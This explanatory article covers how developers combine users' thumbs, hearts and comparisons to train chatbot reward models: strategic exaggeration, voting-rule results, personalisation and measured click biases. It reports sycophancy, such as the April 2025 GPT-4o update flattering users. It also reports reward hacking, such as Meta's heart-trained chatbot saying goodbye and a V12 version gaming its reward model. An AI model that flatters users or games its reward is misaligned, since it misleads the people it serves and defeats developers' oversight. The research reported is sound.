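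In a large population, exaggeration can move the outcome by at most about 0.21. It reaches that maximum if, for example, 71% of users want a length of 0.71 and 29% want 0. Honest votes would average 0.50, but if everyone votes for an extreme, the average is 0.71.

The developer could use the median, or middle vote, instead of the average. The user who wants 0.7 then gains nothing by voting 1, because the middle vote is still 0.6. But the median can be far from what a large minority wants. If 51% of users want the longest answers (1) and 49% want the shortest (0), the median is 1, while the average is 0.51 whether or not anyone exaggerates.

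*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) describes an experiment in which groups of five people voted on how to divide a budget among three projects. When the average vote set the budget, participants voted for extremes if the best strategy was easy to see, as the theory predicts, and did so less if it was hard to work out. Using a version of the median instead led to more honest votes and better results for the group, although many participants still didn't vote honestly. Chatbot users know much less than these participants did about how their ratings will be combined, so they probably exaggerate less.

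A user who wants longer answers exaggerates by reporting a moderate preference as an extreme one. This has nearly the opposite effect to the helpful reviewer's vagueness, which makes experiences near the next buyer's threshold hard to tell apart. Exaggeration also needs a different remedy, because a trial of fixed length doesn't stop users from competing over the result.

With two buttons, nobody can vote more strongly than a thumbs-up. But a user can still gain influence by rating every answer when others rarely rate any.

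### What happens when a reward model learns from people who disagree

Developers also train reward models on comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two answers. The usual method gives each answer a score u and assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b))).

This leaves out who made the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, and prove (Theorem 3.1) that the scores then rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

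The Borda count can reward lying. Suppose three raters rank answer A first, B second and C last, while two rank B first, A second and C last. Each rater compares every pair, so each answer appears in ten comparisons.

| | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B's two supporters claim that C is better than A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Two raters overturn the preference of the other three by pretending to like A least. If C were a near-copy of B, B's supporters might really prefer C to A, and B would win by the same count without anyone lying. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such near-copies can change the scores.

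A Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% of users who need it and −1 to each of the others, whose time it wastes. Including it is worth 1.2 per user on average, but 80% of comparisons favor answers without it, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

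More comparisons won't fix this, because no method that deterministically learns scores from comparisons alone can always rank answers by their average value to users, even with unlimited data (Theorem 3.4). The ranking is correct if people's opinions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer (Theorem 3.2). That assumption fits random differences in judgement better than it fits the grant, which matters enormously to a few people.

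The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that the rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Thumbs feedback involves no comparisons, so the Borda theorem doesn't apply directly. With enough data, a predictor like Meta's learns the share of users who give an answer a thumbs-up. But that share also depends only on how many people like the answer and not on how much they care, so the grant information would do badly there too.

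### Can a developer make honesty the best strategy?

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

In one of their examples, the first rater cares only about detail and the second only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for friendliness. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer chooses A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail. A's total then appears to be only 0.5, while B's is still 0.75, so the developer chooses B. The first rater's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls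 from 0.5 to 0.

Preventing this can greatly reduce the total benefit to raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters (Theorem 3.5 and Corollary 3.6). The proof relies on a classic result that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between two options fixed in advance. Suppose there are ten raters and the method always follows the first, who slightly prefers an answer that is worthless to the other nine. Those nine would all have loved the first rater's second choice. The method then delivers about a tenth of the possible benefit, even with more data.

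Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions and settling for a method that is nearly strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer, such as detail or friendliness, while allowing for errors in the estimates. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most that anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n) (Theorem 4.1). The loss in average benefit is at most roughly proportional to

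√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The theorems, including Theorem 4.2, assume that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, that the assistant can adjust each feature independently, and that each rater compares enough kinds of answers.

These bounds are more useful for a small team of paid annotators than for a large group of people who rate answers occasionally. Having ten times as many raters would shrink the first term to about a third, but the second would grow tenfold unless each rater made a hundred times as many comparisons. The developer also has to know which comparisons came from the same person.

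Limiting what people can report is a simpler remedy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a developer pools everyone's comparisons, the trained model behaves on average as if it picked a rater at random for each question and copied that rater's choice. This result assumes users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw.

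In the standard model of choice, a rater who prefers one answer to another by 1 unit chooses it 73% of the time, or 95% of the time if they act as though the difference were 3 units. If they are one of ten raters with equal weight, this exaggeration makes the AI about two percentage points more likely to give their preferred answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that raters in this setting always benefit from overstating the strength of a preference, and benefit more the more they overstate it (Corollary 3).

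The advantage disappears if the developer counts only which answer each rater prefers. Each rater then gets one vote per question, and voting honestly is always best (Theorem 2). But a large majority with a weak preference can outvote a few people who care intensely, as in the grant example. In the worst case, the best achievable benefit can be any number of times larger than the benefit from such a method (Proposition 3). The loss was limited, however, in four sets of real choices (kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers) because this pattern of preferences didn't arise in them.

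Thumbs-up and thumbs-down likewise record only a direction. This loses information about how much people care, but it also removes one way to exaggerate. The guarantee holds only if a rater's weight doesn't depend on what they report, and voluntary clicks don't meet that condition if people click more when they feel strongly. The developer could give every user the same total weight, but would have to keep track of who clicked.

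Other proposals offer weaker guarantees against lying or reward honesty over time. Under the method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), groups do best by naming their true favourite and can gain only a limited amount by lying about the rest. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to give honest workers more influence or payment over time, which works only if the same workers keep returning. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that contributors who understand how a developer combines feedback can shape the outcome, so hostile raters can also affect the answers other users get.

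### What personalisation solves and what it leaves

The obvious remedy is to tailor answers to each user's taste. In the first add-on example, suppose the page showed each user only ratings from people with the same taste. Under the intermediate standard, a like would then mean that the add-on was either excellent or the kind that user prefers. The average gain would be 0.20 for both groups, compared with 0.17 for the majority and 0.08 for the minority when everyone sees the same ratings.

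Benkert and Schmutzler cite an experiment by Bohren and colleagues that supports this. Ratings helped consumers when products differed in quality, but not when they differed only in which consumers they suited. Separating the ratings by type of consumer made them helpful in the second case too.

Personalisation also removes a reason to exaggerate, because a user who wants long answers no longer has to outvote people who want short ones. Users may still exaggerate to make the assistant learn faster, as in the earlier example of a user who rejected every long answer.

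The main practical problem is a lack of data. Someone who used the assistant three times a day would leave fewer than two explicit dislikes a year at the rate seen in the large Chinese sample. Halpern and colleagues say training a separate model for each user is infeasible with so little feedback. Developers can instead describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on shared reward components, and estimate those from a handful of choices. Other users' ratings still determine the shared components.

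A developer may need more than one rating from each person just to find out whether people disagree. If each person compares two answers once and the votes split evenly, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases under certain assumptions. This method is harder to use if the developer stores feedback separately from users' identities, as Anthropic does.

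Siththaranjan and colleagues detect disagreement without identifying the raters. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests that people are judging the answer differently. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When the researchers scored answers by the low end of the range predicted by one version of their model, the rate fell to 13%. The model's accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

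Some apparent differences in taste don't reflect real preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A personalised assistant that treated a casual click as a lasting preference would adapt to a taste the user doesn't have.

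Satisfying users' real preferences can still be bad for them. Someone who likes flattery would get more of it, and Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see.

Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone, such as how an assistant should rank patients for a kidney transplant. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest setting a minimum benefit for every person or group, then choosing the option with the highest average benefit among those that meet it. On the chatbot data from 2,387 people, every method they tested without a minimum left some people worse off than if answers had been chosen at random. Setting a minimum protected those people, but stricter minimums lowered the average benefit more.

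## What is known about errors in thumbs feedback?

People sometimes click for reasons that have little to do with how good an answer is, even by their own standards. Companies and researchers have measured several of these errors, and most are biases. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that are warm and agreeable, that say goodbye, or that grant requests the chatbot should refuse. Random error is less of a problem, because large products collect enough clicks to average most of it out.

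The evidence comes from thumbs, heart reactions and the replies people typed next. A typed reply contains more information than a click, so findings about typed replies may not hold for thumbs.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, the bad behaviour was clear by Sunday, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday.

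OpenAI partly blames the update's new thumbs signal. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which "likely" amplified the sycophancy. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

But the thumbs signal was only one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and reports no test in which it removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means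 that something went wrong.

The tests before the launch missed the problem for a related reason. Users in the A/B test liked the new model, but OpenAI judged that test partly by thumbs. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs will flatter them, and a test based on thumbs will show an improvement. An independent measure of flattery could have revealed the problem, but OpenAI's launch tests didn't include one.

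### Averages of many reactions are reliable

Reactions contain real information. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether new users' reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's answers on their first day predicted whether they were still using it in the second week, adjusting for how much each person used it on the first day. A 10-point rise in a user's rate of heart reactions was associated with 1.08 times the odds of staying, compared with 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If 40% of new users normally stay, a 10-point rise corresponds to about 42% staying for hearts, 41% for thumbs-up and 38% for thumbs-down.

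The differences are small, and better answers may not have caused them. People who enjoy chatbots may react more warmly and come back more often, and flattery could also increase both.

Han and colleagues chose hearts for their main experiment. Users give a heart by holding a finger on a message and picking the emoji, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. They trained a reward model on a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict which messages would get a heart. When the model scored one message with a heart and one without, it gave the message with the heart a higher score 85% of the time.

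They then had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta tried it on users. The correlation was 0.95. So although a single reaction is weak evidence about one message, the average over thousands of messages can predict very well how users will react to a new version.

That makes the reward model good at predicting hearts, which may not be the same as predicting good answers. A model that perfectly predicted a biased rating would have a correlation of 1 with that rating and be just as biased. Han and colleagues warn that their reward model mainly captures a positive tone and is poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They recommend using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

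### What a chatbot learns from hearts

Next, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart score. Helpfulness and safety scores had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
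| Unsafe answers to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training led people to give more hearts. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the helpfulness score fell, and the chatbot began to end conversations for no reason. In one example, it replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

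People often react when they are about to leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The heart was probably for the whole conversation, but the training data linked it to a single message, so the reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. Collecting more hearts would have reinforced this error. Reducing the weight on hearts to 0.1 helped. That version also used "bye" more often, but the researchers didn't see it repeat itself.

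Random error mattered in this experiment because hearts are so rare. With a million prompts in each group, the original version received roughly 1,000 hearts and the version with the smaller weight about 1,097. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many. Measuring an increase of 2% to within two points either way would take about 19 million prompts per group. A company as large as Meta can collect that many, but more prompts would not have removed the bias towards goodbyes.

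### Clicks that respond to the conversation instead of the answer

Nie and colleagues, a second team at Meta, had similar problems with their chat characters. They trained models to predict five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the predictors for continuing and for thumbs-up, which performed most consistently, but even these had four biases.

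Users often don't rate clarifying questions and save their thumbs-up for the final answer. Suppose someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, and the assistant asks which program they use, then gives a working formula. The user gives the formula a thumbs-up but doesn't rate the question, even though the formula might have been wrong without it. The predictor therefore learned to score long answers higher than clarifying questions.

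Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night. Nie and colleagues say this pattern reproduced the flattery problem that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. It also led to the goodbyes in the heart experiment.

The share of positive reactions differs a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore do better than chance from the type of conversation alone, without assessing the answer. For example, suppose role-play and image generation each account for half of all clicks, and thumbs-up make up 90% of the clicks in role-play and 60% in image generation. This predictor would score a random liked answer above a random disliked one 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

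Some of the 85% accuracy that Han and colleagues report may therefore come from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. Their comparison of ten chatbot versions avoids this problem, because all ten answered the same prompts.

Han and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single ratings instead of comparisons. They took a public dataset in which annotators had chosen between two answers, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it as good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. But real clicks are harder to learn from than these labels. In the test, every prompt was equally likely to come with a good or a bad label, so the reward model couldn't predict the label from the topic alone.

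The predictors' fourth bias was relying too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. Someone who has been pleased for ten messages may click thumbs-up on a mediocre eleventh, and a frustrated user may click thumbs-down on an answer that is finally right.

Nie and colleagues also cite V12, a failed version of their chatbot, as a reason for caution. A reward model based on conversations with the public rated V12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions scored 50–65%. A reward model based on internal conversations rated V12's answers higher only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tested V12 on users, one measure of how much people used the product barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that V12 had learned to score well on the first reward model in ways that didn't please people, and now aims to keep such scores below 65%.

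V12's failure shows that training too hard on any imperfect score can backfire, and they don't blame thumbs for it. Because of that failure and the four biases, they use the thumbs-up predictor only to help rank candidate answers.

Chatbots can also develop unwanted behavior for reasons other than ratings. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Someone who saw only the finished chatbot might have concluded that users were rewarding emojis.

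### Unhappy users may click more often

Another bias arises because the people who click aren't typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) says people leave feedback when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites a deployed system where raw feedback suggested that 34% of answers were good, but the corrected estimate was 83%.

If both numbers are right, users were about 9.5 times as likely to leave feedback after a bad answer as after a good one. Out of 100,000 answers, 83,000 would be good and 17,000 bad. If one good answer in 1,000 gets a rating, the good answers would get 83 positive ratings. At 9.5 times that rate, the bad answers would get about 161 negative ones, so 34% of the ratings would be positive.

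This would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how good the assistant was, but it may do little harm when a developer compares two versions. Suppose a new version raises the share of good answers from 83% to 85%, and people's clicking habits stay the same. The share of positive ratings then rises from 34% to 37%, so the better version still ranks higher. The ranking can be wrong if the new version also changes who clicks, for example by attracting more people who want role-play.

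The paper's remedy builds on a standard survey method. The developer divides conversations into similar groups, estimates the quality within each, and averages the results, weighting each group by its true size. This corrects for some groups leaving more feedback than others. On its own, it can't correct for unhappy people clicking more often than happy people in the same group.

Typed replies also skew negative. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. On eBay, by contrast, buyers were less likely to leave a rating after a bad experience. The obvious reason is that complaining to a chatbot can produce a better answer within seconds and doesn't risk offending a seller.

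### Approval that people may later regret

Thumbs-up clicks can also favour answers that aren't good for the users who click. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to find ones that might distort users' view of reality, replace their own moral judgements, or lead to actions that didn't fit their values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

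The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in Claude's feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had higher thumbs-up rates than average.

This compares different conversations, so their topics may explain part of the result. These risks were most common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and people may click thumbs-up more readily in those conversations whatever the assistant says. A better test would take the same message and show people a validating answer and a more careful one.

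The timing of a rating also biases what it measures, since even a sincere click records only how the answer seemed at the time. Some users who sent messages written by Claude regretted it afterwards, and one said "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before sending would remain in the data as approval.

### Punishing correct refusals

A user who asks for something dangerous may well be annoyed when the chatbot declines. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. They tried removing such cases from the training data with a simple safety filter, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias.

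A small number of these ratings can do a lot of damage. Before training a reward model on 186,000 user reactions from WildChat, Peng and colleagues used a language model to find complaints about correct refusals. They changed the labels of about 572, roughly 0.3% of the data.

The test had two parts. The reward model had to score a refusal higher when the request was sensitive, and a helpful answer higher when the request was harmless.

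| | Sensitive requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% correct | 72.0% correct |
| Without them | 28.5% correct | 97.0% correct |

Without the corrections, the reward model learned to prefer almost any answer to a refusal. The corrections fixed that but also made it score refusals of harmless requests too highly. The overall error rate in the labels would not have revealed this, because the errors were concentrated in a kind of request with few other examples.

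Refusals explain only a small part of users' complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, the second from a website where people compare chatbots. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers they sampled and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among those that drew praise.

Praise can also be misleading. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read the LMSYS examples, they found many users trying to get a chatbot to break its safety rules and encouraging it when it did. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would be training the chatbot to comply with such requests.

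### Is typed feedback too noisy to learn from?

Liu and colleagues concluded that users' replies are a noisy training signal. They trained two small models to imitate answers that users praised and avoid those they complained about, with mixed results. On a set of difficult real-world questions, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 after training on WildChat reactions, while the other's rose from −19.0 to 11.7. After training on LMSYS reactions, the first model's score fell to 21.3 and the second's hardly changed.

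They then tried using the content of the complaints. A stronger model rewrote each disappointing answer to address what the user had said, and the small models learned from the rewrites. With WildChat data, this did better on a test of short questions than training on the stronger model's new answers to the original questions, but it did worse on difficult questions.

Some of the noise came from the software used to identify feedback in the replies. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and agreed fairly well with each other about which messages were feedback. GPT-4o-mini, which they used to label the rest, found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Thumbs avoid this problem because a click is clearly feedback and clearly positive or negative.

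Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluations are also at fault. They asked models to improve 1,000 real answers that users had complained about, with or without the complaint included in the prompt. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

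They then used a strong language model to compare the two versions, as many studies do. Even when only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. If language models often fail to detect the problems that users point out, a study that uses them as judges will underestimate the value of feedback.

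There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, a language model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human checker's (a score of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, in a second experiment where the researchers had planted the errors themselves. In that experiment, seeing feedback also raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small one's from 43% to 78%. Second, correcting an answer after a complaint is easier than learning to avoid the same mistake with the next user.

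Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each complaint contained a lesson for everyone who asked the same question. It judged that only 47.9% did, and a human checker agreed with most of its decisions. A typical complaint without such a lesson came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then mentioned that it should be vegan.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn lasting lessons from users' replies, without ratings or a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user objects. The method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen the objection first. Training then makes a word less likely if the objection counts against it, and more likely if the objection supports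 it.

After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. A smaller model improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but did slightly worse on difficult maths and coding prompts.

Peng and colleagues also had good results with a reward model. On a test that pairs correct answers with wrong ones written in a more attractive style, their model chose the correct answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. It did worse than most of those eight on another standard test. Using it to train a chatbot raised the chatbot's average score over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6.

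Reactions don't always favour style over substance. The heart predictor was bad at spotting false answers, while a reward model based on typed replies was unusually good at it. Peng and colleagues suggest that people complain when a long answer turns out to be wrong. People often explain what went wrong when they complain, whereas a heart mostly shows that someone felt good.

They also found that reward models were consistently better when the same number of reactions came from ten times as many people. One person's odd habits affect everything that person rates, so errors average out less over a thousand reactions from one user than over one reaction from each of a thousand users.

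### What two buttons leave out

A typed complaint can explain what was wrong with an answer, but that detail is lost when a developer turns the complaint into a number. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of one comment that calls an answer redundant but correct and another that calls an answer compact but full of typos. Both might become a score of 0.8, although the answers need different changes. Mixed or uncertain comments may have no obvious score.

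Their alternative is to train a model on answers and the comments they received, so that it learns what kind of answer gets what kind of comment. The developer can then ask the model for an answer that would get a very favourable comment. In early experiments, this matched or beat strong methods that use numerical scores.

A thumbs rating loses even more information than a score between 0 and 1. Both comments could come with a thumbs-down, or with a thumbs-up if the users were in a good mood. This loss is coarseness, since the developer can't learn from either click what to change.

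### Thanks for a failed attempt

Politeness might look like the deliberate vagueness in the review model. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied how politeness affects a small shopping assistant that learns every night from the attempts its users seemed to like. The users were simulated, and some thanked the assistant for trying before they gave up on it. A separate model used their reactions to select the attempts the assistant learned from.

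One version of this reader counted polite thanks as success. In three of five runs, the assistant's performance collapsed after the first night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. In four of its five runs, the assistant stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks. Performance in those runs later declined, apparently because the assistant had too few lessons left to learn from.

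A second experiment simulated customer service in which the customers couldn't see whether the assistant had carried out their request. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the lessons the customer had thanked the assistant for a failure. Better interpretation can't solve this, because the customers didn't know that anything had gone wrong. Similarly, a user who gives a thumbs-up to code they haven't run doesn't know whether it works.

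Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, assistants with more failures among their lessons tended to end up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The assistants were very small models that learned only from their own work, so one bad lesson did more damage than one false thumbs-up would among millions of clicks.

### Could concern for later users explain these errors?

In the review model, raters are vague about experiences that would leave the next person close to giving up on the product, and clear about very bad ones. The errors in these studies instead depend on tone, topic, when the conversation ends and whether users got what they asked for.

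| What the studies found | Type of error | Would a wish to help later users produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| People reward flattery, warmth and validation | Bias | No. It gives later users worse answers and no extra information. |
| People click when leaving and ignore clarifying questions | Bias | No. It depends on timing, not on how good the answer was. |
| People complain about correct refusals and praise rule-breaking | Bias | No. These users want something for themselves. |
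| People leave more feedback after bad answers | Bias | No. The model predicts that mildly unhappy people stay silent. |
| People thank an assistant that has failed | Bias | Unlikely. They do so even after complete failures, which the model's reviewers would report. |
| People rate answers whose results they can't check | Noise, or bias if failures usually look like successes | No. The rater has nothing to hide. |
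| Reactions are rare, and individual raters have odd habits | Noise | No. |
| Different complaints become the same thumbs-down | Coarseness | Not needed. The buttons do this to everyone. |

Some raters may still hold back a mild complaint for the sake of others, and none of these studies compared people's clicks with their private opinions. But the known biases are large enough to change how a chatbot behaves, and a developer would have to remove them to detect a subtler effect.

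## Does merging moderate ratings help?

A developer can blur ratings even if the raters don't. It decides how many buttons to show and which ratings to keep, and the review model might seem to recommend merging the moderate ones. That could mean any of four practices:

- putting one neutral button between thumbs-up and thumbs-down
- counting everyone who doesn't click as neutral
- collecting ratings on a finer scale, such as one to five, and then merging the middle grades
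- asking people to compare two answers, and discarding the pairs they found about equally good before training on the rest

The theorem about reviews doesn't directly support any of these. Smirnov and Starkov show that vagueness in reviews helps only by keeping the next buyer buying, but a developer who merges chatbot ratings loses detail without gaining extra trials.

Merging does no harm in one part of the model. The second of three buyers can just tell the third "buy" or "don't buy", because the third has only that decision to make and no later buyer needs the detail. But the second buyer's advice already takes the earlier review into account, while a chatbot user's click reflects only one experience. The developer has to combine thousands of these clicks, so detail that seems trivial in each rating can matter in the total.

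### How much a click reveals about average quality

Suppose a developer wants to know the average quality of a new answer style, and users' experiences follow a bell curve around that average. Fisher information measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown number such as this average. Ratings carry a lot of information if a small change in quality would noticeably change what people click. Information from separate ratings adds up, so if each rating carries half as much, the developer needs twice as many for the same precision.

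For a rating with several options, the information is the sum, over all the options, of

(change in the option's probability per unit of quality)² / (the option's probability).

If quality is measured in standard deviations of users' experiences, an exact report on a full scale carries information of 1.

Now suppose everyone has to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the cut-off is exactly at the true average. Half of users click each button. The bell curve's height at its centre is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so if quality rises by a small amount d, the share of thumbs-up rises by 0.399d and the share of thumbs-down falls by the same amount. The information is

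0.399²/0.5 + 0.399²/0.5 = 2/π ≈ 0.64.

Two buttons therefore keep 64% of the information, so it takes about 1,570 clicks to match 1,000 exact reports. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no yes-or-no message can do better when experiences follow a bell curve. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) proves that a cut at the centre is also best for a wider class of symmetric distributions. For the logistic curve, which has slightly fatter tails, that cut keeps 75% of the information.

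With a neutral button, there are two cut-offs, at a distance a on either side of the average. A small rise in quality moves as many people into the neutral group as out of it, so only the other two buttons contribute:

2 × (height of the curve at a)² / (share of users beyond a).

The information is largest when a is about 0.61 standard deviations. Then 27% of users click thumbs-up, 46% neutral and 27% thumbs-down, and the information is 2 × 0.331²/0.270, or about 0.81. So a neutral button keeps more information than a forced choice but less than a full scale. Five well-placed grades would keep 92% of the full scale's information. According to *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013), once there are about 16 or more grades, doubling their number cuts the loss to a quarter.

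These figures are based on the assumption that everyone leaves a rating and applies the same standard. They also don't measure bias. If people reward flattery, a finer scale will measure that preference more precisely.

### When almost everyone clicks thumbs-up

Two buttons do much worse when quality is far from the cut-off. If the average is two standard deviations above it, 97.7% of users click thumbs-up, and an improvement can change the clicks of only the remaining 2.3%. The height of the curve at the cut-off is then 0.054, and the information is

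0.054² / (0.977 × 0.023) ≈ 0.13.

The table compares this with a neutral button whose cut-offs stay fixed at 0.61 standard deviations on either side of the middle of the scale. The last column shows what remains if the developer discards the neutral ratings and doesn't know how many there were.

| True average | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | With a neutral button | Neutral ratings discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
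| At the middle of the scale | 64% | 81% | 81% |
| One standard deviation above | 44% | 66% | 33% |
| Two standard deviations above | 13% | 31% | 4% |

Discarding neutral ratings is harmless in the top row because their share doesn't change when quality changes slightly. When quality is higher, improvement mostly turns neutral ratings into thumbs-up. In the bottom row, a developer who discards the neutral ratings sees 99.5% thumbs-up and can hardly tell when the answers get better. Ordinary thumbs data may look much like the last column if people with middling experiences don't bother to click.

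A developer could move the cut-off instead. The best position depends on the quality the developer is trying to estimate, but the 2017 paper on one-bit measurements describes a procedure that adjusts each question based on earlier replies and eventually gets the full 64%. In practice, once nearly everyone says an answer was useful, the developer could ask whether it was excellent. Ratings from before and after the change wouldn't be comparable, so it would make sense to show both questions to random groups of users for a while.

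### Merging the middle of a finer scale

If experiences follow a bell curve, the information lost by merging a group of them, compared with reporting each one exactly, is the group's share of all ratings multiplied by the variance within the group. Merging therefore loses little information when the experiences in the group are nearly alike or the group is small.

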